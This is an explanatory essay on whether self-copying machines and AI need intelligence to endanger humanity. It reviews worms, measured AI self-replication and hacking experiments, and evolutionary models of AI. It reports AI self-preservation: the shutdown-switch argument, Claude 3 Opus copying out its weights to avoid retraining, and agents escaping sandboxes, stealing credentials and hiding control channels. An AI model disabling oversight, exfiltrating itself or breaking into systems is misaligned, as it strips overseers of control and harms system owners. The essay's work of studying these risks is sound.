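The critic was mainly asking what people should work on, and a simple machine could be a low priority and still be dangerous. *Grey Goo Requires AI*, a later post on the same forum, makes the stronger claim that replicators threaten human survival only if they become intelligent. It lists what a self-copying machine needs, including an energy source, a way to move, tools for mining and refining, a blueprint, and a rule for deciding what to do next, which could be as simple as "go straight".

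The post then imagines a machine instructed to move one kilometre west, build a copy and repeat. A cosmic ray deletes the "k" from "km" in one machine. It then builds a copy every metre, and its descendants soon outnumber the others. Another machine has a faulty compass and leads its descendants north. The author expects such errors to cause damage, but thinks most of the machines would remain so stupid that anyone could pick one up and scrap it for parts. In the author's view, they would endanger everyone only if they evolved intelligence, as animals did, so research on keeping AI under control would cover the risk.

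Readers raised two objections. The first was that good engineering could prevent the mutations. If each machine checked its blueprint against a 256-bit code before building, a random error would go unnoticed about once in 10<sup>77</sup> cases, as long as the checking equipment worked. Such machines would never evolve intelligence, though they would also never adapt to a defence.

The other objection concerned a machine that looks like an ant, has a poisonous bite, hides in dark corners and copies itself every hour from wood, plastic or flesh. Picking up the machines works only while there are few of them. A thousand people who each destroyed one every ten seconds would remove 360,000 an hour. That would stop the population from growing only if they started before it passed about 360,000, which one machine's descendants would do in 18 to 19 hours. The calculation ignores the limits on food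 and heat that would slow real growth, but it also ignores the hiding, which would make the machines harder to destroy.

The post's author accepted that machines like these could cause a catastrophe, but argued that they would have to outsmart people to kill everyone. Yet people can be far more intelligent than a threat and still have no defence against it. Smallpox killed people for many centuries before Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and eradication took almost two centuries more. Superior intelligence gives people a good chance of finding a defence eventually, so a simple replicator is most dangerous if it is fast. The ant also got its hiding places and poison from a malicious designer, so the post could more easily defend the weaker claim that a replicator able to kill everyone probably needs intelligence somewhere in its history, even if it has none itself.

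### Why a planner might protect itself

The best-known argument for treating intelligence as the decisive factor is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to keep itself running and gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed this up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," a line quoted in Quillette.

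Suppose a program has a 90% chance of completing its job if it keeps running, and its operators have a 30% chance of switching it off first. If the program leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. If it can disable the switch without anyone noticing, its chance is 90%. A program that always picks the action most likely to succeed will disable the switch, even if nobody gave it fear, ambition or a desire to survive. It will also acquire money, computers or helpers whenever doing so raises its chance of success. Such a planner would resist countermeasures deliberately, whereas a simple replicator survives them only if it happens to have the right traits.

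The conclusion holds only if the program foresees the shutdown, has some way to prevent it, pursues a goal under which being switched off is unacceptable, and looks far enough ahead. Krueger and his critic discussed systems that consider only the next hundred-millionth of a second. Such a system would gain nothing by disabling a switch that somebody might press tomorrow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat the argument as conditional and deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist its operators.

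Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the argument confuses two kinds of goal. Animals have drives that persist from one situation to the next, because ancestors without them left fewer offspring, whereas a program has a narrow target that lasts only as long as its task. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. Boudry makes the same distinction about deception. A moth with a misleading wing pattern does not know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread if the pattern works. No language model gets copied more often because it fooled a user, so he regards deception by language models as an imitation of human behaviour that serves no interest of the model's own. He accepts that natural selection could produce AI with real drives, but only after millions of rounds of copying in the wild.

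His essay continues a dispute with the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They had warned about evolvable AI, meaning systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can evolve by selection. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. A system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself. They add that people can test a complex AI only by observing its behaviour, and such tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. This is a good reply on the question of harm, because a person deceived by an imitation is still deceived, but it does not establish that the deception serves any lasting aim.

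A reader commenting on Boudry's essay replied with a 2026 case in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader says the agents stole credentials and moved their control channel from one public service to another over a weekend, without human help. The reader calls this self-preservation in practice and argues that it took no malice, only great competence at a given task. A comment under an essay is weak evidence of why the agents acted this way. But if the account is accurate, they gained unauthorized access and evaded detection without any evolved drive, as instrumental convergence predicts.

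The incident does not show that the agents would have protected themselves after the task was over, so Boudry may still be right that they have no lasting drives. But an unfinished task is enough to give a system a reason to avoid being switched off. If people give AI systems tasks that last for months, that reason could also last for months, even if the systems had no goals afterwards.

### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

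Most machines make things simpler than themselves. A lathe makes bolts, and a car factory makes cars but never another car factory. If this were true of all machines, any line of machines that built machines would get simpler with each generation until it ended. Von Neumann argued that this decline happens only below a certain level of complexity. Above it, a machine can build another as complex as itself, and changes to its instructions can result in a more complex machine.

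*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that von Neumann called this level the "critical size of complication" but never defined it exactly. The paper suggests measuring it by the length of the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce itself. For a sense of scale, a bacterium produced in 2016 by a team led by Craig Venter has only 473 genes, and its DNA holds about 130 kilobytes of information, less than many phone photos. It lives in a laboratory broth that supplies many of the substances it needs. A computer virus can be much shorter because the computer does the copying. The threshold therefore depends on how much the surroundings provide.

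The definition does not include intelligence, so bacteria are above the threshold and a chess program that beats every human player is below it. But a machine above the threshold will not necessarily become more complex. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), von Neumann required a true self-reproducer to be able to pass on mutations as well as copy itself. The paper adds that this ability makes the evolution of complexity possible but does not guarantee it. Von Neumann's own example would never evolve, because nothing in its world causes mutations.

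Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply similar reasoning to AI. In the 2026 *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* article that began their dispute with Boudry, they argue that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before" it reaches human-level intelligence. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they expect an AI that copies itself efficiently to divert energy and other resources that people need to survive. They worry most about an AI's ability to copy itself with inherited changes, which is essentially von Neumann's requirement. On this view, a system that can do so may be more dangerous than one that merely matches human intelligence.

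The history of life supports only part of this. Microbes crossed the threshold more than three billion years ago and have killed enormous numbers of people without becoming intelligent, so a replicator can do great harm while it remains simple. But evolution took almost all of that time to produce anything that could reason about its surroundings. Software might change much faster. The summary in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* lists code written by AI among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution, and a capable model could write a missing function instead of waiting for a mutation to supply it. The model would need intelligence to work out which function is missing, so the fastest route past the threshold still depends on intelligence, which the threshold was supposed to make less important.

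Even so, tests of intelligence alone could miss a dangerous replicator. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators also assess an AI system's ability to evolve, and that the assessment include the software around the model.

### Machines with one dangerous ability

Many possible systems lie between a mindless replicator and a machine that outthinks people at everything. Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that an AI might need only one "crucial capability", such as hacking, designing biological weapons or manipulating people. How good it would have to be depends on how well people defend themselves against that skill. An AI could therefore be dangerous even if it were worse than most people at many other things.

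Sotala distinguished an advantage large enough for complete domination from a smaller one that would be enough for a catastrophe, which he defined as damage on the scale of ten million deaths or more. Ten million people are about 0.12% of the world's population, so a single ability could be enough for a catastrophe but far from enough for extinction. It might lead to extinction if something else did the remaining tasks. If an AI were good only at designing microbes, a microbe could spread without its help, but the AI would still need a laboratory and someone willing to follow its instructions.

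Sienicki and Sienicki address the objection that only a superintelligence, an AI far beyond people in every field, could threaten human survival. They argue that a system's power depends on its autonomy, its resources, the authority people give it and its connections to other systems, as well as its intelligence. A modest program that is allowed to shut down part of an electricity grid can do more damage than a far more intelligent one that only gives advice. Their expression for effective power combines these factors but does not specify how, so it can't be used to calculate how much authority would make up for a given lack of intelligence.

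Such a system may cause harm through incompetence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates the danger that a system succeeds at something people do not want from the danger that it fails at something they do want. If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, one mistake can occur in all of them at once. More intelligence would reduce the danger of failure. A better warning system, for example, would not have mistaken sunlight for missiles in 1983.

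A system that people depend on may not even need to defend itself. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people may hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals, banks or power companies cannot work without, even though they could. They concede, however, that none of this shows that a moderately capable AI could cause extinction. On their argument, serious harm does not require superintelligence, but anyone who claims that a lesser system could kill everyone would still have to explain how each safeguard fails and why nobody survives.

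### Whether general intelligence endangers those who have it

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence may make any species that has it less likely to survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. The survivors of past mass extinctions tended to be small animals with varied diets, and brainpower does not appear to have helped. Larger brains do seem to help individual birds live longer, but mammals with large brains face a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly. Klotz calls general intelligence the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to its own species. He concludes that even an AI whose goals matched those of people would have the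 same problem.

The comparison of ages is unfair to humans because the horseshoe crabs in the fossil record belong to many species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. The unbroken line of human ancestors goes back as far as that of the crabs. Klotz also picks the most durable of the lineages that lack general intelligence and leaves out the far larger number that died out. Only one species has had general intelligence to this degree, so nobody can calculate a survival rate for species that have it.

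The mass extinctions do not test the claim either, because no species alive at the time could have understood what was happening. Klotz admits that a sufficiently intelligent species might be able to deflect an asteroid, but calls this speculative. It has become less speculative since 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

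Other organisms also create dangers for themselves. The oxygen from cyanobacteria was poisonous to much of the life around them, and many geologists think it helped bring on a worldwide ice age. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the island of most of its lichen. A hard winter followed, and when the biologist David Klein counted the herd in 1966, he found 42. The herd later died out. These cases are weaker than the human one, since the cyanobacteria survived and the reindeer were only one herd of their species. But they show that an organism can destroy the conditions for its own survival without general intelligence.

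Klotz's argument is stronger as a claim about invention. Nuclear arsenals, lunar factories and mirror bacteria all come from human planning, so intelligence adds ways in which everyone might die. It also adds ways to prevent those deaths, and the fossil record cannot show which effect is larger. Whether a dangerous AI would also endanger itself matters little to people.

### Where intelligence is hard to leave out

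Intelligence is most clearly needed to make the first working machine. Evolution produced bacteria without a designer, but it had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years. Even the self-copying programs in the digital soup appeared on computers people had built, in a language people had written. Nobody has described a plausible way for a physical replicator or a doomsday device to originate without intelligent makers.

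Killing the last survivors is also difficult. If a machine killed all but one in a million of the 8.2 billion people alive, 8,200 would remain. To bring the expected number below one, it would have to cut each person's chance of escape below one in 8.2 billion. A machine that spreads blindly tends to miss people who are already isolated, such as submarine crews and the staff of polar stations. A simple machine could still kill them if it made the air, soil or food supply deadly for longer than their stores lasted. Otherwise, something would have to search for them, and searching unfamiliar places for people who are trying to hide requires intelligence.

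The same is true of a long struggle against people who understand the threat. A simple replicator might win by spreading before they respond, or because its designers anticipated the defences. If it loses that head start, its opponents can study it and combine several methods against it, while it can only vary at random.

Software that outlived humanity would need the most intelligence of all. It would have to keep mines, power stations and chip factories running through breakdowns no one had foreseen. A fixed program could do this only if people had already automated the whole supply chain and provided a solution for every failure that might occur after they were gone.

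## Software that copies itself: what has been measured

Nobody has built grey goo or a mirror bacterium, but people have been releasing self-copying programs for decades. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone opening a file or passing on a disk. Worms show how a replicator with no intelligence fares against people trying to remove it. More recently, researchers have tested whether language models can copy themselves.

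### Two worms without intelligence

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. It got into computers through a few weaknesses in common software and by guessing passwords. On each computer, it checked whether another copy was already running. Morris expected some owners to fake a "yes" as a defence, so he programmed the worm to ignore that answer one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the computers were too slow to use.

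The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers within about a day. This is little better than a guess, based on the belief that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and sent out fixes, and the outbreak ended within days. Many sites had disconnected from the network by the time the fixes went out, which protected them but delayed their repairs.

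The Slammer worm of January 2003 was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. It sent copies of itself to random addresses and infected any computer it reached that ran a Microsoft database program with a particular flaw. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected computer would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer did infect at least 75,000, but it took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines because its own traffic clogged the network. It contained no instructions to damage anything, but it disabled cash machines, delayed flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

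Slammer spread faster than any person could react, but network operators then stopped it by blocking the kind of message it used. Restarting a computer erased the worm, and installing a patch that had been available for six months permanently protected the computer from it.

### What the history of malware can show

Boudry expects that defenders would keep self-copying AI in check, partly because of the record of computer viruses, which he considers its closest existing counterpart. He points out that decades of malware have passed without "truly catastrophic outcomes". He concedes that self-copying AI could become resistant to removal and would probably be very hard to stamp out. In *Contagion on the Internet* (2002), the microbiologists Wassenaar and Blaser had already compared computer viruses with microbes and described a similar equilibrium between infection and defence.

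A few decades without a catastrophe don't rule out a yearly risk that few people would accept. If the chance of a catastrophic worm had been 5% every year, the chance of seeing none in the 38 years since Morris's worm would still be 0.95<sup>38</sup>, or about 14%. The record does make a much higher yearly risk unlikely.

Most self-copying software on record does not improve by itself. Some viruses rewrite their own code so that security software fails to recognise them, but they still do the same thing. Malware usually gets better because a programmer has written a better version. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over home routers and cameras, and its operators used them in an attack that knocked Amazon, Twitter and other sites offline for many users. Michael Bailey, a security researcher who co-wrote a study of Mirai, explains in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*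 that it ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. An AI that did this work itself would be new, but he doubts that anyone has convincingly demonstrated one.

Most malware authors want money or information, so they need their victims' computers to keep working. NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data in 2017, was an exception and caused an estimated ten billion dollars in damage. There are few other recorded attempts to do as much harm as possible.

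Worms that improve without a programmer are beginning to appear in laboratories. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, June 2026) described a prototype that learns as it spreads. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reported that such malware could make decisions that human hackers normally make, though not all experts saw cause for panic. The AI company Anthropic tested a related idea by giving new copies of an AI records of what earlier copies had done. The new copies' success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian news report from 24 Chasa. Boudry's comparison is weakest for programs like these, because defenders would no longer be competing only against human programmers.

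### Language models told to copy themselves

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. These can take up more than 100 gigabytes. A working copy also needs a powerful computer, software to run the weights, and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, so anyone can copy them. The weights of commercial models such as Claude and GPT normally stay on servers their developers control.

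Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 AI systems built on open-weight models. In each trial, the researchers told the system to replicate itself in a separate computing environment and gave it the login details, but it had to work out the steps itself. They also left some necessary items off the list of required software to see whether the system would notice. A trial succeeded if the new copy was running and answered a greeting.

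Of the 32 systems, 11 copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times out of ten. One with 14 billion parameters (weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. By early 2025, some freely available models could copy themselves if somebody gave them access to a suitable computer. A model spreading to computers whose owners didn't want it would have to get that access itself.

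RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025, covers more of the skills a model would need to copy itself but tests each one separately. Its 20 families of tasks include buying time on a cloud provider's computers and passing the identity checks of a financial service. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would score 52%.

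The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported rapid improvement in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. On 11 of the RepliBench tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computers, but struggled to install a copy of themselves and to keep access to the computer afterwards.

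A model can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four consecutive stages, it would finish 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 13%, of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the stages differ in difficulty and a model that passes one may be more likely to pass the next. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

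### Breaking in as well as copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that combined the main steps of self-replication. Researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up a deliberately vulnerable computer and instructed an AI agent to break into it and install a working copy of a model. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests.

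| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
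| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, and the number before the "B" gives their size in billions of parameters. Air and colleagues emphasize the rates that exclude refusals. Those rates are more relevant to criminal use, because a criminal could reword the request or retrain an open-weight model until it stopped refusing, but they overstate how often an unmodified model would carry out the task.

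The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. If Claude Opus 4.6 started a chain of infections, its 81% success rate would apply only to the first step, and the weaker Qwen model would have to carry out the rest.

The researchers tested whether Qwen copies could make further copies. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The main obstacle was turning control of a target into a working copy. The model gained full control in 64% of runs at the first step and in 94% and 96% at the later ones, but it turned that control into a working copy only 30% of the time at the first step and 7% at the third. Air and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the agent running out of working memory or a file transfer taking too long, which better software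 might fix. Each step used a different target, so the figures do not show that the copies got worse.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others after a single instruction. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three would succeed only once in 27 tries on average, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what would usually happen.

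The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple weakness, no active defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The instructions also named the target, so the agent did not have to search for one. The tests show that models can now carry out the whole process in easy conditions, but the percentages do not apply to the internet at large.

### When copies would sustain themselves

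Whether a program keeps spreading depends on how many attempts each copy makes and how often they succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a copy makes n attempts before someone removes it, its reproduction number is R = p × n. The program keeps spreading only if R exceeds 1, so n must exceed 1/p. A copy needs about 17 attempts at a success rate of 6%, and about 3 at 33%. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6 of its 421 runs at the third step, and at that rate a copy would need about 70 attempts.

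An R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak. If each copy makes 30 attempts with a 6% chance of success each, R is 1.8, but some copies leave no successors by chance, and a chain that begins with a single copy dies out about a quarter of the time. Anyone who wanted the program to spread could make this less likely by releasing several copies.

Air and colleagues estimate that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. A copy that tried once an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, and even if only 6% succeeded, its R would be about 14. If defenders removed each copy after ten hours, R would fall to 0.6 and the program would die out. Companies would probably notice a copy in less than ten days, since a 119-gigabyte transfer is easier to spot than a stolen password. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic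 says* describes a trade-off between stealth and speed, because a program that copies itself quickly produces a lot of unusual traffic.

The larger difficulty may be finding machines to copy to. A language model needs a computer with powerful graphics chips and plenty of memory, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding such computers with exploitable weaknesses. Suppose a copy lasts ten days and needs two days to find each suitable target, so it makes five attempts. R is then 0.3 at a success rate of 6% and about 1.7 at 33%. If owners repair half of the vulnerable machines, each search takes twice as long, and R falls to 0.8 even at the higher success rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows how repairing some machines could protect the rest, as vaccination also protects unvaccinated people.

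### How much intelligence the copying needs

The gains between model generations suggest that intelligence matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. Opus 4 had gained full control of the target in every run, so Opus 4.6 did better because it more often finished the long and awkward installation. Pan and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.69 between success and scores on a broad test of language models' general ability, so differences in ability could statistically account for about half of the variation in success.

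But Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single graphics chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, matched GPT-5.4, then one of the most capable models, at copying itself. With so few runs, the true success rate of either could be from about 20% to 50%. The comparison was also uneven, because Qwen could hand the copying to a second agent with fresh working memory, while GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session. Still, the result suggests that copying requires a certain level of skill, and that a small model can reach it without being nearly as capable at other things. Size is a poor measure of that skill, since the 27-billion-parameter model did better than the older one with 122 billion.

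Software that relies on a language model to spread also has to copy the model to each new machine. The files for Qwen3.5-122B are about 300 million times as large as Slammer. Slammer could run on any computer with the right flaw and doubled in seconds, whereas the model needs scarce hardware and takes most of an hour to copy. But the model can find a different way into each target, which Slammer could not do. A replicator that could think would probably spread more slowly than a worm like Slammer, but would be harder to stop by repairing a single flaw.

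In experiments Anthropic published in October 2026, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat*, the models capable of spreading between devices on their own were too large to run on cheap hardware. Researchers ran a language model across 15 linked, cheap television boxes, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. A 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes. In another test, a model with 744 billion parameters spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth. It was too large for the devices, so it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on each. None of the other open-weight models could complete the process alone.

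Anthropic expects small models to close the gap by the end of 2026. Bailey agrees that self-replicating models are coming, but points out that the break-in Anthropic tested was trivial. He expects AI mainly to take over work that human attackers already do. For now, simple malware has spread much further. Kimwolf, a conventional program that takes over devices, has infected more than two million of them, according to 24 Chasa.

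### Whether anything has spread on its own

Almost all of these experiments measured whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it would try unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, but models have tried to copy themselves in settings designed to elicit this behavior. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group. Pan and colleagues also report cases where a system working on an unrelated task found signs of a planned shutdown and copied itself without an explicit instruction.

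Müller and colleagues cite these cases, along with the Palisade experiments, as evidence that uncontrolled evolution could be near. They describe the copying in the Palisade tests as "unauthorized", but Palisade's researchers owned the targets and had told the agents to break in. The tests support the claim that models have much of the necessary ability, but they are not evidence that a model would decide to use it.

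In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed how "rogue" agents might maintain themselves without an owner. It considered agents that earned money, for example through email fraud, and used it to obtain computers. METR found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale. Such agents could multiply without breaking into anything. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B that rented its own chip at Palisade's prices would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to run, and R would exceed 1 if the average copy earned enough to pay for itself and at least one successor before someone shut it down. The agents' ability to do great harm would depend on what they could do besides multiply.

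Some developers stopped using the ability to replicate autonomously to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards, while measurements of that ability were rising. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger protections. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level of protection. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to those it only researches, so a high score no longer delays a release. Both companies can still test for it, and Anthropic evidently does.

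The agent incidents of 2026 involved break-ins, but none is known to have led to self-sustaining spread. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted test environment and exploited real weaknesses, but Air and colleagues note that it did not transfer its weights or replicate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's models. Pan and colleagues explain that copying only the harness of such a system does not make it independent, because every copy stops working when the company turns off the model. To spread on its own, an agent would need to take the weights with it or switch to a model it could run elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in October 2026, after both incidents, that no fully autonomous self-replicating AI yet existed.

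## How selection acts on artificial agents

Selection can act on AI systems even if they do not copy themselves. Wheat depends on farmers to sow it, but it has changed a great deal since they began choosing which seed to keep. Companies choose among programs in much the same way when they install one on many more computers and drop another that customers disliked.

### Lewontin's three conditions

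In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heredity). In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. None of these conditions requires genes, so software can also meet them.

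When people use AI, the model multiplies, and so do the agent program (or harness) around it, the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) and the firm that sells or uses them. Each has its own kind of copy and generation.

| What multiplies | A copy | A generation | What affects its rate of multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | The same weights on another computer, or a model retrained from them | One round of retraining, or one release | Developers' budgets, users' choices |
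| Agent program | Another installation, or a revised version of the code | One revision | How well it does its jobs, and who adopts it |
| Prompt | The same text in another system, perhaps reworded | One reuse | Whether people think it works |
| Firm | Another firm that takes over its methods, or the same firm a year later | No natural unit, but a financial year will do | Profit, investment, imitation |

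Prompts and agent programs vary because people constantly reword and revise them. Variation among models is less obvious. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems have no natural heritable variation, because many models are single, finished objects that cannot generate variants. It proposes adding random changes to the copies. It is right that there is nothing to select among identical copies of one file, but developers produce variants whenever they retrain a model for a new purpose. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this to continue because armies, companies and private users want different things from AI.

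Heredity is perfect when someone copies a file and much weaker from one release to the next. A new model trained from scratch inherits no weights from the old one, though it may inherit the design, the data and the training methods. Hendrycks counts any such similarity as enough. Lewontin's 1970 wording is stricter, because it requires success at multiplying to pass from parent to offspring. A model might spread mainly because its maker bundled it with popular office software. Its successor could resemble it in every technical respect and still fail without the bundle. Firms have the weakest heredity, since the staff who carry their methods leave and rivals copy those methods badly.

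Some models, programs and firms clearly multiply faster than others, so all three conditions hold to some degree, most clearly for prompts and agent programs. According to Lewontin's later version of the conditions, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, any trait that meets them "may be expected to evolve". This is not enough to determine which traits meet the conditions or how fast they will spread.

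### How fast a variant spreads

The odds of a variant are the share of the population that has it divided by the share that does not. Its relative fitness, r, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the number its rivals leave. Each generation multiplies the odds by r, so after t generations:

odds = starting odds × r<sup>t</sup>

This follows from a rule in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026). Under this rule, a type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. Dividing the variant's share by its rivals' share cancels the average.

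For a variant to grow from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. With a 5% advantage (r = 1.05), this takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 188 generations. With a 50% advantage, it takes about 23. As with the doubling replicators, the change is small at first. With the 5% advantage, the variant has only about 9% of the population after 47 generations, but it reaches half after 94 and 91% after 141.

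The length of a generation matters as much as the selective advantage. If developers released a new model every six months, 188 generations would take 94 years. For a prompt that people rewrote every day, the same number would take about six months. Hendrycks imagines AIs that alter their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and at 1,000 alterations an hour, 188 generations would take about 11 minutes.

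These figures assume a large population. A variant that starts from a single copy, such as a self-copying program, can die out by chance. In the simplest models, this happens about nine times in ten with a 5% advantage and about four times in ten with a 50% advantage.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage whose members choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. The members could be trading programs that each put all their money into one of two markets. One market pays out in 70% of generations and the other in the remaining 30%, and every program in the wrong market goes broke. A lineage that always picks the better market beats its rivals in most generations, but dies out the first time that market fails. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 70% of members choose the better market and 30% choose the other.

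Each good generation multiplies the 70/30 lineage's odds against a lineage that splits evenly by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each bad one multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Ten typical generations, seven good and three bad, multiply them by 1.4<sup>7</sup> × 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.3, an advantage of roughly 9% per generation. An observer who watched only a few good generations would have expected the lineage that always picked the better market to win.

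### Selection and redesign in one equation

The odds rule also assumes that copies are exact. In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price published an equation that does without this assumption:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is the amount of some trait in one individual, such as the percentage of jobs in which an agent breaks a rule, and z̄ is the population average;
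- Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next;
- w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average number;
- z′ is the average amount of the trait in that individual's copies;
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and E is the average over all individuals.

The covariance is the selection term. The rest is the copying term, which measures how copies differ from their originals, weighted by how many copies each original leaves. This term mostly reflects random mutation in biology, but it includes deliberate redesign in AI.

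Suppose 50 careful agents break a rule in 10% of their jobs and leave one copy each. Another 50 careless agents break a rule in 30% of their jobs but finish more work, so they leave 1.5 copies each on average. The average rate of rule-breaking is 20%. The next generation has 50 careful agents and 75 careless ones, so the average rises to (50 × 10 + 75 × 30)/125 = 22%. The selection term is +2 percentage points.

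If developers adjust every copy so that it breaks rules 5 percentage points less often, the copying term is −5 and the average rate of rule-breaking falls to 17%, even though the careless agents multiply 50% faster. Selection in this population can never add more than about two points per generation, because it acts only on the difference between the two types. Developers who repeat the adjustment every generation will therefore easily outpace selection.

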